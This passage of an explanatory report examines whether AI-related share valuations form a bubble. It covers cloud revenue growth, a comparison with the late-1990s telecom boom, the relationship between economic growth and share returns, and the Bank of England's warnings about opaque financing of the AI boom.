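This evidence is less clear than it looks. Three of the five falls followed peaks between 2018 and 2022, and the index has since risen well past all of them. The Shiller ratio is also high when profits have grown fast, because it divides the share price by average earnings over the past decade. For example, a $200 share that earns $10 a year now but averaged $5 over the decade has a Shiller ratio of 40 and an ordinary price-earnings ratio of 20. The Shiller ratio overstates the danger if earnings stay at $10, but not if they fall back.

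Revenue is the most direct test of whether customers want the new capacity. Google's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and 48%, 63% and 82% in the next three quarters. Microsoft's Azure grew 40% and later 48%. Growth usually slows as a business gets bigger, so this acceleration is strong evidence of demand.

AI revenue isn't yet enough to pay for all the investment. In Wachter and Wachter's least ambitious scenario, the AI sector has to produce about $2 trillion a year, up from about $0.7 trillion before the boom. The three largest cloud companies had revenue of about $350 billion in 2025. If that grew 40% a year, it would take between four and five years to add the missing $1.3 trillion. AI also earns money outside the cloud, for example by improving Meta's advertising, but part of cloud revenue goes on electricity and other purchases. The 2026 growth rate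 would therefore be about fast enough if it lasted until 2030.

Some of the demand also comes from AI labs, which pay for computing partly with money from investors, including the cloud companies themselves. The labs' own sales are therefore an important check on that demand. Wang and Chen think the labs' revenue may be growing fast, but suspect that the labs' valuations depend on this circular funding and on optimistic assumptions about profit margins.

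Wang and Chen look for a bubble in each part of the industry. They find solid support for the valuations of the largest listed infrastructure companies, whose revenue and profit margins are already high. They see signs of a bubble in the valuations of private AI labs, in AI application companies with thin profits and in speculative data centre projects. Their evidence for the infrastructure companies includes Nvidia's record revenue, which shows what data centre owners are willing to spend. This is weaker evidence than what AI users are willing to pay, because that spending would disappear in the "earnings bubble" that Wilson and Chang fear.

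### The late 1990s

Telecommunications and internet companies attracted a similar wave of investment in the late 1990s. Wilson and Chang list four warning signs from that period. The last column adds what has changed since they wrote in July 2026.

| | Late 1990s | AI boom, July 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology investment as a share of GDP | Record for its time | Above that record | Still rising |
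| Profit margins | Fell | Rose | Profits still growing fast |
| Company borrowing | Rose sharply | Stable | Rising quickly at hyperscalers |
| Current account deficit (roughly, the excess of imports over exports) | Widened | Narrowed | Trade deficit close to its record |

Investment is the clearest similarity between the AI boom and the 1990s one. The five companies' worldwide spending was equal to 1.2% of US GDP in 2025, below the telecommunications industry's peak of about 1.5%, and should far exceed that peak in 2026. Wang and Chen cite another Goldman estimate that AI capital spending will rise from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. Wilson and Chang add that the AI boom has so far been shorter than the 1990s boom and involves fewer industries.

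Profit is the clearest difference from the late 1990s. Companies then invested more while their margins shrank, so they had to borrow. The hyperscalers could pay for most of their construction out of earnings until 2025. But two of the three signs that looked reassuring in July have since weakened. Hyperscalers' bond sales will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, according to a Bank of England estimate in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The trade deficit has also widened again, partly because of imported AI equipment.

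Wilson and Chang note that household incomes and consumer spending are also growing more slowly than in the late 1990s, so there would be less to cushion a fall in AI investment.

Share prices fell before spending did in the 1990s boom. US technology shares rose ninefold in the five years to March 2000 and then fell 82% in two and a half years, according to TEBI's *AI and stock returns*, an article on a British investment website. Businesses kept increasing their spending on equipment and software for much of 2000 and cut it in 2001. British railway shares also fell first in the 1840s. They doubled by 1845 and had lost two-thirds of their value by 1849, while Parliament approved the most new lines, 272, in 1846.

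Record spending in 2026 therefore doesn't mean that share prices are safe. But spending doesn't always fall after share prices do. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day in January 2025, and the hyperscalers then spent more than ever.

Patient investors in US technology shares were not ruined, even if they bought at the worst time. From 1995 to 2014, these shares returned 10.5% a year, against 9.9% for the whole market. By the end of 2014, only people who had bought between January and September 2000 were still behind. Wang and Chen cite a similar finding that, for industries in general, a crash is more likely after a very steep rise, but average returns are not necessarily lower.

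### Economic growth and shareholders' returns

Even if AI makes the US much richer, shareholders might gain little, because faster growth in a country's GDP has not reliably led to higher returns on its shares. The economists Hsu, Ritter, Wool and Zhao compared 21 developed countries from 1900 to 2019 and found a correlation of −0.31 between growth in GDP per person and share returns, as TEBI reports. A correlation that size could easily arise by chance, so it suggests no clear relationship.

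In a shorter period, from 1996 to 2019, growth in earnings per share had a correlation of 0.54 with share returns, compared with 0.27 for GDP growth.

Part of the difference comes from new shares. When a company joins the stock market, as Anthropic did in November 2026, the market's total value rises, but existing shares don't earn any more. William Bernstein and Robert Arnott calculated that there were about 5.5 times as many US shares at the end of 2001 as at the end of 1925, an increase of 2.3% a year. They found a similar gap in seven countries that escaped the worst of the 20th century's wars, where GDP grew 3.0% a year and dividends per share only 0.7%. Another part comes from competition, which passes the gains from higher productivity on to customers as lower prices and to workers as higher wages.

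In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500 were about 1.06% of its price. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a return of about 8% a year after inflation, made up of 2.7% on inflation-protected government bonds and 5% for the risk of owning shares. For dividend growth to provide the rest of that return, dividends must grow about 7% a year for ever, ten times as fast as in those seven countries.

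Alternatively, investors may now accept a lower return. If they ask for only 2% extra for the risk, dividends need to grow about 3.6% a year. In January 2026 Vanguard, a large fund manager, similarly projected that US shares would return only 3.9–5.9% a year over the next decade, although it is optimistic about AI and the economy.

These comparisons cover whole countries over many decades, so they are weak evidence on whether Nvidia or Alphabet was worth its price in 2025. Technology can also raise the profits of established companies if they have lasting protection from competitors, which Ritter considers rare. Economists in a survey described by TEBI expect workers' share of US output to fall from 55% in 2025 to 50% by 2050. That would leave more for company owners, though many of these companies are not on the stock market.

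### The Bank of England's assessment

Central banks are more concerned with the damage overpriced AI shares could cause than with whether the shares are overpriced. In December 2025 the Bank of England warned of a "sharp correction" in technology shares and compared US valuations to those before the dot-com crash, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*.

A year later, the Bank of England was more concerned about how companies pay for the boom. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". According to the report, AI investment is supporting world growth but may also be raising interest rates for everyone. The report attributes recent swings in share prices partly to doubts about how quickly companies can build data centres and how much they will earn from them.

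According to *'Not everybody always wins'* (Dina, 2026), the Bank's officials had put AI-related borrowing in 2026 at about $450 billion by the start of October. Morningstar reports that the officials estimate the hyperscalers' total debts and other commitments now exceed $4 trillion, about ten times what the four largest earned in 2025. Many of the commitments are leases and guarantees to separate companies that build the data centres, and do not appear as debt in the hyperscalers' accounts. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the hyperscalers could meet them if AI revenue disappointed.

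Recent falls in share prices have tested the financial system only mildly. Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November, and hedge funds worsened the fall by selling to reduce their borrowing, but other markets were mostly calm. The Bank warns that in a larger fall, investors who lost money on AI shares might also have to sell government bonds, which would raise borrowing costs far beyond the technology industry.
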